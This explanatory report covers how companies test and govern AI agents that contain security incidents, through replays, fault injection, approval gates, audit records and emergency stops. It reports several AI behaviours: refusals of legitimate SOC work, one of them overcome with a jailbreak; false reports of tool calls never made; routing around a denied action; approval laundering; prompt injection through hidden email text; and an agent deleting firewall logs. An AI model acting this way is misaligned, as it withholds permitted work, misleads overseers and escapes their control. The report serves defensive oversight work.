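*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, March 2026) tests how well models both classify alerts and investigate incidents. Eleven models investigated 25 incidents from platforms that train junior analysts and had to answer 229 questions, such as whether anyone had scanned the network and from which address. Four of the models also classified 135 alerts, 55 real and 80 false. Each alert came with a file of recorded network traffic, so the models didn't have to decide where to look for evidence.

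| Model | Alerts classified correctly | Investigation questions answered correctly | Incidents fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 132 of 135 (98%) | 81% | 5 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 127 of 135 (94%) | 82% | 8 of 25 |

GPT-5 was almost perfect at classifying alerts but completed only a fifth of the investigations. Incidents average about nine questions. If errors were independent, a model that answers 82% of questions correctly would fully solve about four of the 25 incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved eight, partly because errors tend to occur together. For example, if a model fails to extract a malicious file from the recorded traffic, it also gets the later questions about that file wrong.

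Some models refused to do the work. GPT-5 produced policy errors until the researchers used a known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. In SecRespond, Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at one of the ten cases, and Wang and colleagues left that case out of the model's average. A SOC has to handle every incident, so its tests should count refusals as failures.

In all three studies, agents that could recognize an attack often handled it badly, by containing too much, repairing too little or stopping before they understood the whole incident. The studies' percentages aren't comparable, because the tasks and models differ. The studies also don't show that agents do worse than people, because none reports how human analysts performed on the same tasks.

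None of the three tested an agent that had both working containment tools and mostly harmless alerts, as it would in a real SOC. OpenSec provided the tools, but every episode included an attack. Jajodia and colleagues included false alerts but gave the agent no containment tools. A company therefore has to run this test itself, with its own alerts and systems.

### What to measure

The following measures cover the main ways an agent can fail.

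| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| False containments | Share of all containment actions, and number per 1,000 alerts |
| Missed attacks | Share of real attacks that the agent dismissed or failed to contain |
| Checked evidence | Share of containments for which the agent had first retrieved trusted evidence about the target |
| Time to containment | Time from the alert until the system's status confirms the action |
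| False reports | Share of tickets listing a search or action that the logs don't confirm |
| Unfinished cases | Share that end in a refusal, a loop or a time limit |

The company should set a limit for each measure before testing, because it is tempting to excuse a bad result afterward. It also shouldn't combine the measures into one score. In the January results, GPT-5.2 had the highest combined reward on OpenSec, even though it made a false containment in 97% of its episodes.

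A model can report work it didn't do, so tests should measure false reports separately. Elastic tests models by planting an intrusion in a live system. It warns that a model may report a clean result from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, without calling it, so Elastic records every tool call and its parameters as well as the model's answer.

### Replaying past incidents

The first test uses alerts the company has already resolved. They should include harmless alerts in roughly their normal proportion, because testing only on famous incidents can't reveal the base-rate problem. For example, the phishing agent might get 1,000 old phishing reports, including the 20 that led to a stolen account.

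The replay needs a searchable copy of the logs. If it stores only the searches the original analyst ran, the agent gets no answer when it tries a different search. Tsegai and colleagues avoided this by loading recorded logs into their live SIEM. The copy must leave out anything recorded after the moment being tested, especially the closing note on the ticket, which contains the answer.

State-changing calls should go to a simulated EDR and identity system that record them and update their own status. After the agent isolates LT-4471 in the simulation, the next status check should show it as isolated. Otherwise the agent may repeat the call because of an outdated status it wouldn't see in production. The company also has to check its old decisions, because an analyst may have wrongly closed some alerts as harmless. If the agent disagrees with an old decision, a second analyst should review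 the evidence without knowing which answer came from the agent.

Testers should run each case several times. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), six models repeated tasks with no faults, and two runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Jajodia and colleagues still found differences between runs after setting the model to be as predictable as possible, with GPT-4o varying most on the harder incidents.

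A replay can't show how an attacker would react to containment, because the recorded attacker always does the same thing. To test this, the company can stage attacks in a test environment or use a simulator such as OpenSec. Both need realistic detail, because Barnes found that models were less willing to contain anything when the simulated evidence lacked information about its source. A test without such detail could make an agent look safer than it is.

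### Injecting timeouts and wrong results

Recorded incidents mostly come from days when the tools worked. The next test repeats some of the replays with faults added on purpose. For the phishing agent, they could include these:

| Injected fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The sign-in search times out | The alert stays open until a search succeeds or an analyst takes over |
| The search returns nothing because it covered the wrong hours | The agent notices the wrong time range and searches again |
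| The EDR system isolates the laptop, but the reply gets lost | The software reads the laptop's status before repeating the call |
| The laptop is asleep and the request waits in a queue | The ticket lists the isolation as pending |
| The device lookup returns a colleague's laptop | The server rejects the isolation because the device doesn't match the alert |
| The password reset fails after the isolation | The laptop stays isolated and an analyst gets a call |

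Wrong results deserve more tests than visible errors because agents are less likely to notice them. In Kraishan's 1,920 trials, agents treated an explicit error as a problem 91.3% of the time, but a plausible wrong value only 58.8% of the time. The second figure overstates their ability to detect wrong values, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. The models were fairly small or old, so a current agent may notice more.

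A larger model may not handle tool faults any better. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) built a fault injector that sits between an agent and its MCP servers. They based its mix of faults on problem reports from 1,774 public MCP projects. The faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a model with 120 billion parameters lost at least as large a share of its normal score as one with 20 billion. Most agents still finished their tasks but gave worse answers. The test was harsher than normal use because about nine in ten of the injected faults were permanent. The two models also came from a single family.

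*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes testing software that records the real tool replies an agent receives, then runs the case again with one reply changed. An engineer can add a fix and repeat the run with the same fault. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used a wrong result. If the agent takes a different path during the second run, the software sends its later calls to the live tools. A security team must therefore connect the software to test systems, or the agent could isolate a real laptop.

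The outcome of a run can also mislead. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same result even though the agent had different information afterward. Suppose the device lookup returns the wrong owner for a laptop. If a later log search shows the right owner and the agent ignores it, the agent has failed to use available evidence. If no later call shows the right owner, the agent could not have discovered the mistake, and only a check in the server could have prevented the false containment. The test log should therefore include what the agent read after the fault.

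### Running beside analysts

Next, the agent can investigate live alerts with read-only credentials and record what it would have contained, while analysts handle the same alerts as usual. The analysts shouldn't see the agent's answer until they have made their own decision, because otherwise comparing the two would partly measure how much they trust the agent.

This stage includes conditions that a replay leaves out, such as new kinds of alerts, slow systems and late logs. It also shows whether the agent would have been faster than the analyst. If the agent proposes the correct isolation two minutes after the alert and the analyst acts after forty, the company has a good reason to continue.

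The agent should run on every alert of the type being tested, not just the ones analysts choose. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a field study in which researchers worked as SOC analysts and then invited their colleagues to use an investigation agent on real alerts for four months. Use was voluntary, which works well for studying whether analysts find an agent useful but less well for estimating error rates, because analysts may use the agent mainly for certain kinds of alerts.

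Without permission to act, the agent never has to deal with the effects of its own actions. For example, it doesn't have to continue an investigation after isolation has interrupted the laptop's connections. The company should also plant harmless test attacks during this stage, since real attacks may be too rare for it to measure how many the agent misses.

### Allowing a few reversible actions

Before the agent acts on an employee's computer, the team should have it isolate and release a few spare laptops through the production EDR system. This tests the real credentials, limits and status checks, which the simulated system only imitated.

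The company can then allow one or two actions that are easy to reverse. For the phishing agent, these could be isolating ordinary office laptops and blocking a domain for an hour. Password resets should wait because nobody can undo them. At first, the company might limit the agent to one department, working hours and three isolations an hour, and have an analyst review every action the same day. The next section covers whether a person must also approve each action in advance.

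The team should decide beforehand what would end the trial. I'd return the agent to read-only access after any false containment the team can't explain, and after any ticket that lists an unconfirmed action as done. A false containment with a known cause, such as an outdated device list, may only require fixing the cause and repeating the relevant tests. If the trial goes well, the company can add departments, hours and actions one at a time, so it can trace any new problem to a particular change.

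### How little a clean record proves

If the agent completes 300 independent trials without a failure, the company can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 1%. An agent with a 1% failure rate would have about a 5% chance of the same result (0.99 to the power of 300). At that rate, an agent that carries out 50 containments a week would fail about once every two weeks.

If an agent completes a series of trials without failing, its highest plausible failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. After 40 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 7%, and it takes 3,000 such trials to lower that limit to 0.1%. In Jajodia and colleagues' study, GPT-5 made no mistakes on the 80 false alerts, but its true error rate on such alerts could still be as high as about 3.7%. At that rate, 980 harmless alerts would lead to about 36 false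 containments, more than the number of real attacks in the example.

Missed attacks are even harder to rule out. If 2% of alerts are real attacks, 1,000 alerts contain only 20, and an agent that catches all 20 could still miss about 14% in the long run. Testing it on 300 attacks would take 15,000 alerts, or five months at 100 alerts a day. This shortage of real attacks is the main reason to add replayed and planted ones to the live trial.

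Trials also have to be independent and similar to the agent's future work. Running 30 old incidents ten times each doesn't give 300 independent trials, because the agent may handle all ten runs of an incident well for the same reason. Attackers change their methods and may look for cases where the agent fails. The calculation doesn't allow for this, so even a long record without failures doesn't justify removing the limits in the servers.

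### Changes that require retesting

Test results apply only to the combination of model, prompt, tools and software that the company tested. A change that looks like an improvement can make the agent worse. In SecRespond, Kimi K2.6 scored 43.0% on planning, while the older K2.5 scored 50.7%. Wang and colleagues also gave some models written investigation procedures based on their own company's incident-response work. These procedures usually helped. They raised GPT-5.4's planning score on one computer from 26% to 83%, but lowered GLM-5.1's detection score on another by 12 points.

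Asking an agent to check its own work can also make its decisions worse. In Tsegai and colleagues' study, one self-review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 correct ones into errors. Another corrected 25 and turned 132 correct ones into errors. Kraishan added an instruction to check every tool result and found no effect on how often agents noticed faults. Tsegai and colleagues got better results when a separate agent challenged each proposed decision and another made the final one. This design missed only 3.1% of attacks, though it sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

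| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Model, model version, reasoning setting or reply limit | All replays and fault tests, then a new period beside analysts |
| Prompt, written procedure or review step | All replays, including those with injected text |
| A tool's definition, code or default values | Replays and fault tests that use the tool |
| New tool or wider permission | All replays, then a period beside analysts for the new action |
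| Agent framework or retry settings | All fault tests and a sample of replays |
| New detection rule or log source | Replays of the affected alerts, with a new estimate of how many are real |

The last row is easy to overlook because the agent itself hasn't changed. But if a new rule doubles the number of harmless alerts, the agent will make about twice as many false containments at the same error rate.

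The company needs to know when a change happens. It should request a fixed model version where the provider offers one and store the version with every case. If a vendor hosts the whole agent, the contract should require notice before the vendor changes the model or prompt. The company can also run a small set of replays every night to catch unannounced changes. If the results shift, the agent should go back to read-only access until the team finds the cause.

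## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Testing gives a company a rough idea of how often its agent makes mistakes, but the company still has to decide which mistakes it can risk without a person checking first. An approval gate allows an action to run only after an authorized person agrees. It can prevent false containments but also delays containment of real attacks.

### Setting autonomy action by action

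The same agent can have different levels of autonomy for different actions. Four levels are enough for most SOCs:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Propose | The agent recommends an action, and an analyst carries it out in the product's own console |
| Ask first | The agent prepares the call, and software runs it once an analyst approves |
| Act and report | Software runs the call at once and notifies an analyst, who can reverse it |
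| Act | Software runs the call and logs it |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving an agent little autonomy at first, extending it as operators learn how the agent behaves, and reducing it after failures. They also advise classifying each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether someone can reverse it. Urgency also matters in containment, because an attacker can act while an analyst decides.

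The phishing case could start with these levels:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Who suffers from a mistake | Urgency | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs, look up the laptop | Nothing to undo | Hardly anyone | High, since later steps depend on it | Act |
| Isolate an office laptop | Yes, except for lost work | One employee | High | Act and report |
| Disable an ordinary account | Yes, except for lost work | One employee | High | Act and report |
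| Reset the password | No | One employee | Low once the account is disabled | Ask first |
| Block an unfamiliar domain for an hour | Yes | Usually few people | Medium | Act and report |
| Block a file-sharing service | Yes, except for failed transfers | Several departments | Medium | Ask first |
| Open a ticket | Yes | The next shift, if the ticket is wrong | Low | Act |

Disabling the account isn't one of the six original calls, but it gives the analyst time to decide about the reset.

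The two domain blocks use the same tool but have different levels, so a policy based only on tool names won't work. MCP's tool annotations have the same limitation. The company needs a list of its important systems, accounts and services, and the gateway or server has to check each target against it. For example, a laptop that runs a hospital's pharmacy shouldn't be treated like an ordinary office laptop of the same model.

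### The break-even rule

A simple calculation shows when containment is worth the risk of a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *C* the cost of a false containment, and *L* the loss that acting prevents. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the company pays *C* if there was no attack. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting is cheaper when

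*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

With invented figures, the threshold differs greatly between two machines:

| Machine | Cost of a false containment (*C*) | Loss prevented (*L*) | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | $500 | $50,000 | about 1% |
| Payment server | $200,000 | $300,000 | 40% |

*L* has to be a net figure because isolating a payment server stops payments whether or not the attack is real. If isolation prevents a theft of $500,000 but costs $200,000 in missed payments, *L* is $300,000.

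The rule can justify letting an agent act even when it is usually wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, the agent contained 68 machines and was right about 19 of them, or 28%. If all 68 were office laptops, the false containments would cost $24,500 and the correct ones would prevent losses of $950,000. If they were payment servers, the expected cost of each containment would be about $144,000 and the expected benefit about $84,000, so the company would lose money by letting the agent act.

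If the company followed the rule literally, it would also isolate a laptop after every phishing alert, because 2% of those alerts were real and the threshold is 1%. That would be foolish when a two-minute log search could rule out most of the harmless alerts. The rule compares acting now only with never acting, but a SOC can usually also investigate further or ask an analyst.

### When waiting for a person pays

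Whether to ask depends on two more quantities. Let *D* be the extra loss if a real attack continues while the agent waits, and *r* the share of false containments that the approver stops. Leaving aside the analyst's time and any real attacks the analyst wrongly dismisses, asking first pays when

*r* × (1 − *p*) × *C* > *p* × *D*

Suppose the attack is 60% likely to be real and the approver stops 90% of false containments. Asking first is worthwhile for the payment server if the delay would cost less than $120,000. The limit for the laptop is $300, so even a short wait could cost more than it saves.

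The result depends heavily on how carefully people review requests. If the approver stops only 13.6% of false containments, the limit for the payment server falls from $120,000 to about $18,000. The 13.6% figure comes from an experiment with coding agents, described below.

### What happens when the probabilities are poor

A model's estimate that an attack is 90% likely isn't reliable unless someone has compared such estimates with outcomes. If only 28% of the cases that the agent rates at 90% are real, it will isolate payment servers when it shouldn't. The laptop decision would stay the same, because 28% and 90% are both far above the 1% threshold.

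To check the estimates, a team can collect past alerts that the agent rated around 40% likely to be real attacks and count how many were. This works for common alerts, but attacks on payment servers may be so rare that the team would need years of data. An attacker can also raise or lower the estimate with hidden text in an email. And an agent may act before it has good grounds for any estimate, as the models in OpenSec often did.

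*C* and *L* can be wrong too. Isolating one laptop may cost $500, but isolating every laptop in the call center because of one faulty detection rule costs far more than $500 per laptop. The hourly limits described earlier help here because they don't depend on any estimate.

The rule is therefore better for setting policy in advance than for making live decisions. A company can use it to decide that the agent may isolate ordinary laptops but must ask before isolating servers, then enforce this in code. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise advise that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide when an action needs approval.

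### The disagreement over autonomous response

Six cyber agencies from five countries wrote the guidance that limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They argue mainly that nobody can yet predict or evaluate agents well enough to trust them with more. Small changes in wording can affect evaluation results, and agents may behave differently when tested. Until evaluation methods and standards mature, the agencies advise organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritize reversibility and risk containment over efficiency. An agent that is uncertain should stop by default and refer the case to a person.

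The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six, has repeated the warning. According to Greenberg, the NCSC considers an agent unready for deployment if the organization can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. The UK Defence Journal quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, on recent incidents in which frontier models took unsanctioned actions on the open internet. Those incidents support caution in general, but they didn't involve a tightly limited tool for isolating laptops.

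Advocates of autonomous response argue that approval takes too long. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they compromised to another, and the fastest took 27 seconds. If an analyst needs 40 minutes to approve isolating a computer, an attacker moving at the average speed has already reached a second one. CrowdStrike sells products for fast response, so the figures suit its business, but it also observes many intrusions directly.

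A briefing that the SANS Institute (2026) released in April with the Cloud Security Alliance and two other groups makes the argument more explicitly. Its risk register, reproduced in *Mythos-ready Security Program*, includes slow detection and response and notes that the time needed to authorize containment "[was] designed for human-paced threats". In one weekend, more than 60 people contributed and over 250 security chiefs reviewed it. That shows wide concern among practitioners, but the register entry is a judgment and doesn't measure how many losses faster approval would prevent. The register also describes AI agents as necessary against fast attacks, yet privileged and insecure by default.

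In his blog post *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, disputes the idea that only AI can keep up with fast attacks. He points out that fast automated attacks are decades old. In 2003, SQL Slammer worm infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. Hutchins argues that existing preventive defenses can stop even very fast attacks, and that language models are among the slowest forms of automation.

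His last point weakens the case for agents more than the case for automatic containment. An agent that makes several model calls before it acts may not beat an attacker who needs only 27 seconds, but a playbook that isolates a laptop when it detects known ransomware might. Speed is a good reason to authorize some reversible actions in advance, whether a playbook or an agent starts them, but a weak reason to let an agent choose freely among all its tools.

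The agencies advise limiting agents to low-risk tasks, but they also describe safeguards for riskier ones, such as requiring several agents to agree when the stakes are moderate and also requiring a person's approval when they are high. A company could reasonably classify isolating an ordinary laptop as low-risk, provided the agent has passed its tests and someone can release the laptop quickly. That label would be much harder to defend for isolating a payment server or a domain controller, which handles sign-ins for a whole network.

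### What an approval should show

A prompt that reads "Allow `isolate_device`?" leaves out almost everything the analyst needs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in real products show only a raw command on one line. More detailed prompts, such as a preview of the changes or an outline of the plan, usually apply to file edits and whole plans.

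For the phished employee's laptop, a better request could look like this:

```text
Isolate LT-4471 (d-7c19e2), used by employee7, sales department
Effect:       no network access except to the EDR system
To undo:      one command, takes effect when the laptop is online
Evidence:     sign-in from a new country at 14:15 (identity log)
              link opened at 14:05 (proxy log)
Not checked:  VPN logs unavailable
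If you wait:  the attacker may reach other computers
Expires:      14:31
```

Ordinary code should fill in the target, effect and evidence from the security systems. If the model writes them, a hidden sentence in the phishing email could mislead the analyst as well as the agent. The line about missing VPN logs matters because an agent trying to get a quick answer may present only the evidence for its proposal. The "To undo" line is included because *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether people can recover from an action.

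*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it, so even a complete description of the action may not be enough. In the earlier example, a request to tag a computer as `infected` looks harmless unless the analyst knows that the tag triggers isolation. The approval software should show such consequences, or the company should remove the indirect route to isolation.

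### What an approval should bind

The analyst's decision also has to apply to exactly the call that runs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the one the software executes. This could happen in a SOC if the agent gets approval to isolate LT-4471 and then sends the payroll laptop's identifier. A stored approval can prevent it:

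```json
{
  "approval_id": "ap-3107",
  "tool": "edr_prod.isolate_device",
  "arguments": { "device_id": "d-7c19e2", "alert_id": "A-1093" },
  "expected_version": 7,
  "evidence": ["ev-209", "ev-211"],
  "evidence_hash": "sha256:5b0e...",
  "approved_by": "analyst3",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-04T14:31:00+01:00",
  "idempotency_key": "k-8f3e21"
}
```

The server compares the call with this record and refuses it if the tool, device or alert differs. As in the earlier isolation call, it also refuses if the laptop's status has since changed, and the idempotency key lets the call be retried without isolating the laptop twice. The hash, a short fingerprint of the evidence, lets an investigator check later that nobody has altered what the analyst saw.

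The expiry time prevents a reasonable approval from taking effect after the situation has changed. An approval given at 14:21 to isolate a laptop shouldn't still work the next morning, when the employee may be presenting to a customer. If the laptop is asleep, the company needs a rule for how long the request can wait. For example, it could stay valid for an hour and then go back to an analyst.

MCP servers can ask for confirmation with an `input_required` result, but the client supplies the answer, so a faulty or compromised client could send a "yes" that no person gave. For containment, the analyst should sign in to a separate approval page, and the gateway or server should verify the stored approval. The NSA notes that some MCP implementations don't support codifying approvals, so a company should check for this support before relying on a vendor's confirmation window.

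*Let the Agent Do It?* raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way to get the same result. If an analyst refuses to let the agent isolate a server, the agent might still do so by changing a tag or blocking the server's address. The gateway should therefore treat a refusal as covering every known route to the same effect for that case, until a person reopens the decision.

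### Why many prompts produce careless consent

The best measurement of approval fatigue comes from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

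An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People rejected only 6 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product, and its post gives no figure for how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment. The testers worked in a test environment where nothing of theirs was at risk, so a trained analyst protecting a real network may well be more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

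In normal use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. This may be because people think harder about a plan, or because a plan gives them more to disagree about, such as the design of a feature. Either way, approving a whole containment sequence at once would interrupt people less often than approving each step, provided the approval lists every target and the software refuses any step outside it.

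Smaller studies also suggest that people approve prompts without reading them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of consent in MCP with 16 participants, only 3 reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

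A SOC could easily generate enough prompts for this to matter. At 3,000 alerts a day, the example agent would request about 204 containments, 147 of them false. Analysts might stay attentive at first because they reject so many requests. If the agent improves until nearly all its requests are correct, analysts may stop checking them closely when the remaining errors are hardest to spot. No study cited here measured fatigue among SOC analysts, so a company should measure it by planting a few wrong requests and counting how many its analysts reject. The software must block the planted requests even if someone approves them.

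*Let the Agent Do It?* warns against dropping the approval step just because an analyst has approved the same action many times, since this may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Permissions with clear limits are safer than a general "always allow". For example, a SOC might let an agent isolate office laptops in one department without approval until the end of a shift, but still require approval for everything else. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with a tool that offered suitable limits.

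### SOCpilot and the effect of written policies

*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies can avoid unauthorized actions by putting their approval policy in the model's prompt. It used 200 real incidents from a SOC in the financial sector. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote two response plans per incident, one with the policy in the prompt and one without, for 800 plans in total. The models could propose only five actions and couldn't carry them out: collect forensic evidence, isolate a computer, reset administrator credentials, block an outgoing address, and restore a computer to service.

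For comparison, the researchers used 1,147 tasks recorded in the SOC's SOAR system to reconstruct what the analysts had done. Software assigned each task to one of the five actions by keyword. The analysts' plans are therefore a simplified record of their work, rather than plans they were asked to write for the study.

A verifier, which is ordinary software with fixed rules, then checked every plan:

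| Rule | What the verifier does if a plan breaks it |
|---|---|
| Isolate a computer if the logs show a particular sign of remote control by an attacker | Adds the isolation |
| Collect evidence before restoring a computer | Adds the collection step |
| Get approval before restoring a computer | Removes the restoration |
| Get approval before isolating a computer | Removes the isolation |

The first rule could correct a model that hostile text had persuaded to do nothing. But none of the 200 incidents contained the sign that triggers it, and no plan broke the second rule, so only the two approval rules had any effect. The researchers showed separately, using a larger set of rules not applied to the main results, that the verifier can also add and reorder steps.

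| Model and prompt | Plans with an unapproved action | Restorations removed | Isolations removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no policy | 36% | 65 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with policy | 87% | 173 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2, no policy | 54% | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2, with policy | 47% | 89 | 9 |
| Analysts | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The verifier removed 466 unapproved actions in total, none of which the analysts had also taken. When the researchers repeated the whole test three times, it removed between 422 and 435 restorations each time.

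The same policy text more than doubled Claude's violation rate and slightly lowered GPT-5.2's, though Barbieri and colleagues consider GPT-5.2's change too small to matter in practice. They mention possible causes for the difference, including the providers' safety training and the way each model ranks instructions, but didn't test them. Almost all of Claude's increase came from unapproved restorations, which rose from 32.5% to 86.5% of its plans. The policy may have drawn Claude's attention to restoration as a normal step in a complete response. The models had to return a list of actions with no field for marking one as "only after approval", so a plan that assumed approval would come later counted as a violation.

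### How much of SOCpilot's violation rate comes from missing data

The researchers had no access to the SOC's approval logs, so they inferred approvals from the same keyword mapping that produced the analysts' plans and treated any action without an inferred approval as unapproved. No analyst task in the data corresponded to restoring a computer, so every restoration a model proposed counted as a violation, even if a supervisor had approved one.

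Restorations make up 431 of the 466 removals. Without them, the share of plans with a violation would fall from 36–87% to 4–4.5%, with almost no difference between models or prompts. The remaining 35 violations also seem to reflect the data. The analysts' records contain 191 isolations, which leaves nine incidents without one if each incident had at most one. Each combination of model and prompt had eight or nine isolation violations. The models apparently proposed isolation for almost every incident, and this counted as a violation only when the analysts had not recorded an isolation.

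The totals of removed actions also exactly match the totals of restorations and isolations that appear only in the models' plans. This explains why the analysts had no violations and why the verifier never removed a step they had taken. Both results largely follow from how the researchers inferred approval, so they don't show that analysts always follow policy or that the verifier was right to remove those actions.

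The violation rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often models ignore approval rules. The study does show that adding policy text can change a model's plans in an unexpected direction, and that code can enforce the rule whatever the model plans. DIGIT reports that the NCSC wants instructions to state when an agent must stop and ask, but warns organizations not to rely on prompts alone. Long tasks can push important constraints out of the model's context.

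A SOC that adopts such a verifier would probably send unapproved actions to an analyst instead of deleting them. The researchers calculated that analysts would then keep every proposal, but the plans would match the recorded responses less closely. With the policy in Claude's prompt, for example, analysts would have also taken 67% of the proposed actions instead of 93%. Some of the extra approval requests might be useful, but all would add to approval fatigue.

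The verifier also couldn't fix omissions it had no rule for. The analysts' records include 191 resets of administrator credentials, so four sets of plans matching those records would have contained 764. The models left out 515 of them. As in SecRespond, the plans often lacked a step needed to keep the attacker out. The test covered one institution, a selected set of incidents and five possible actions, so another SOC would need to repeat it with its own cases and rules.

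### Keeping an audit record

After a false containment, an investigator has to reconstruct what the agent read, what it requested, who approved the call and what happened. For each state-changing call, the company should store:

- the alert, the model version and the version of the policy that applied
- the evidence the agent had retrieved, including failed and partial searches
- the exact call, and the rule or person that allowed it
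- what the approver saw, and how long the approver took to decide
- the product's reply and the status that software read back later

NSA recommends adding cryptographic hashes of results to logs where feasible. It also wants logs to connect actions across sessions and help detect anomalies such as repeated requests and failed authorizations. Recording how long an approver took is useful because a long series of two-second approvals suggests that nobody is reading the requests.

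The record should also include the model's explanation, but it can't replace the other entries. A model that isolates a laptop can give a plausible reason that had little to do with the text that led to the tool call.

The agent must not be able to change this record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent with broad write access that installs security updates. When a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, it does both. The agencies advise keeping agents in environments that can't write to logs, and holding every request to delete logs until a person approves it. In practice, the gateway and the security products should send their entries directly to the SIEM, under accounts that the agent can't use. This doesn't protect the record if the agent can delete SIEM entries through a broad query tool.

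Complete records can become very large, and the agencies warn that repetitive text can hide important information. A company can keep the items listed above for every state-changing call and store full transcripts for a shorter time. Logs also contain personal data and sometimes passwords, so they need their own access limits.

### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

The NCSC advised organizations in August 2026 guidance to make sure they can halt an agent immediately. This includes restricting its network access and its connection to the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Without the model, the agent can't choose new actions, but calls it has already made can still take effect. The wrapper may keep retrying a request to isolate a device, and the EDR system may have another request queued for a laptop that is asleep.

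A complete stop therefore has several steps:

1. The gateway refuses all new calls from the agent, including retries.
2. The company's server cancels pending tasks and queued actions where the product allows it.
3. An administrator cuts the agent's connection to the model and revokes its tokens, which may still work on some servers until they expire.
4. Separate software reads the status of every system the agent touched and gives an analyst a list of finished, pending and unconfirmed steps.

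The last step matters most during a real attack. If someone stops the agent after it has isolated the laptop but before it has disabled the account, the attacker may still be signed in. To finish the work, the analyst needs a separate account and access to the product consoles, which a button that only closes the chat window doesn't provide.

Any analyst on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking a manager, because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a series of false containments. Restarting it should require more thought. Software can also stop the agent automatically, for example when it reaches its hourly limit of isolations. Anthropic's coding agent returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and a SOC could use a similar rule. The team should practice stopping the agent during a planted attack, while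 at least one call is in progress, and measure the time from the stop to the last change.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the agent isolates the payroll laptop on payday. One company supplied the model that chose the wrong device, another supplied the MCP server with an outdated device list, and a third supplied the EDR system, which correctly carried out the call. Each supplier can blame another. The company that deployed the agent chose to combine these products, gave the agent credentials and decided that isolation needed no approval.

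The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that chains of agents and incomplete logs make it hard to assign responsibility after the fact. They advise organizations to settle legal accountability and ownership of the risk in their policies beforehand. The NCSC's August guidance likewise recommends naming who is responsible for an agent's operation. The law firm Osborne Clarke, summarizing official guidance in its *Regulatory Outlook*, reminds readers that a human remains accountable for an agent's actions and their consequences.

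The SOC needs to name a person who owns the agent's permissions and can withdraw them. That person can't sensibly be the analyst who clicked "approve" if the request didn't show who owned the device or was the two-hundredth that day. An analyst can be responsible for a decision only with enough information and time to make it.

The company's contracts should provide for notice of changes to the model or tools, access to each supplier's logs, a set retention period for those logs, help with investigations and an agreed limit on liability. Without the logs, the company may be unable to show whether the model, the server or its own policy caused the false containment.

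The agencies' guidance isn't binding, so it doesn't legally require a person to approve each containment action. Its disclaimer describes it as general material, not legal advice. Some laws do apply to the company's wider responsibilities. Article 20 of the EU's NIS2 directive requires member states to make the management of essential and important entities approve and oversee their cybersecurity measures, and to ensure that managers can be held liable for certain infringements. It doesn't mention AI agents. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but under recital 55, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure. A SOC agent therefore probably doesn't become high-risk just because it protects a power company, though one that also evaluates employees' work could fall under other provisions.
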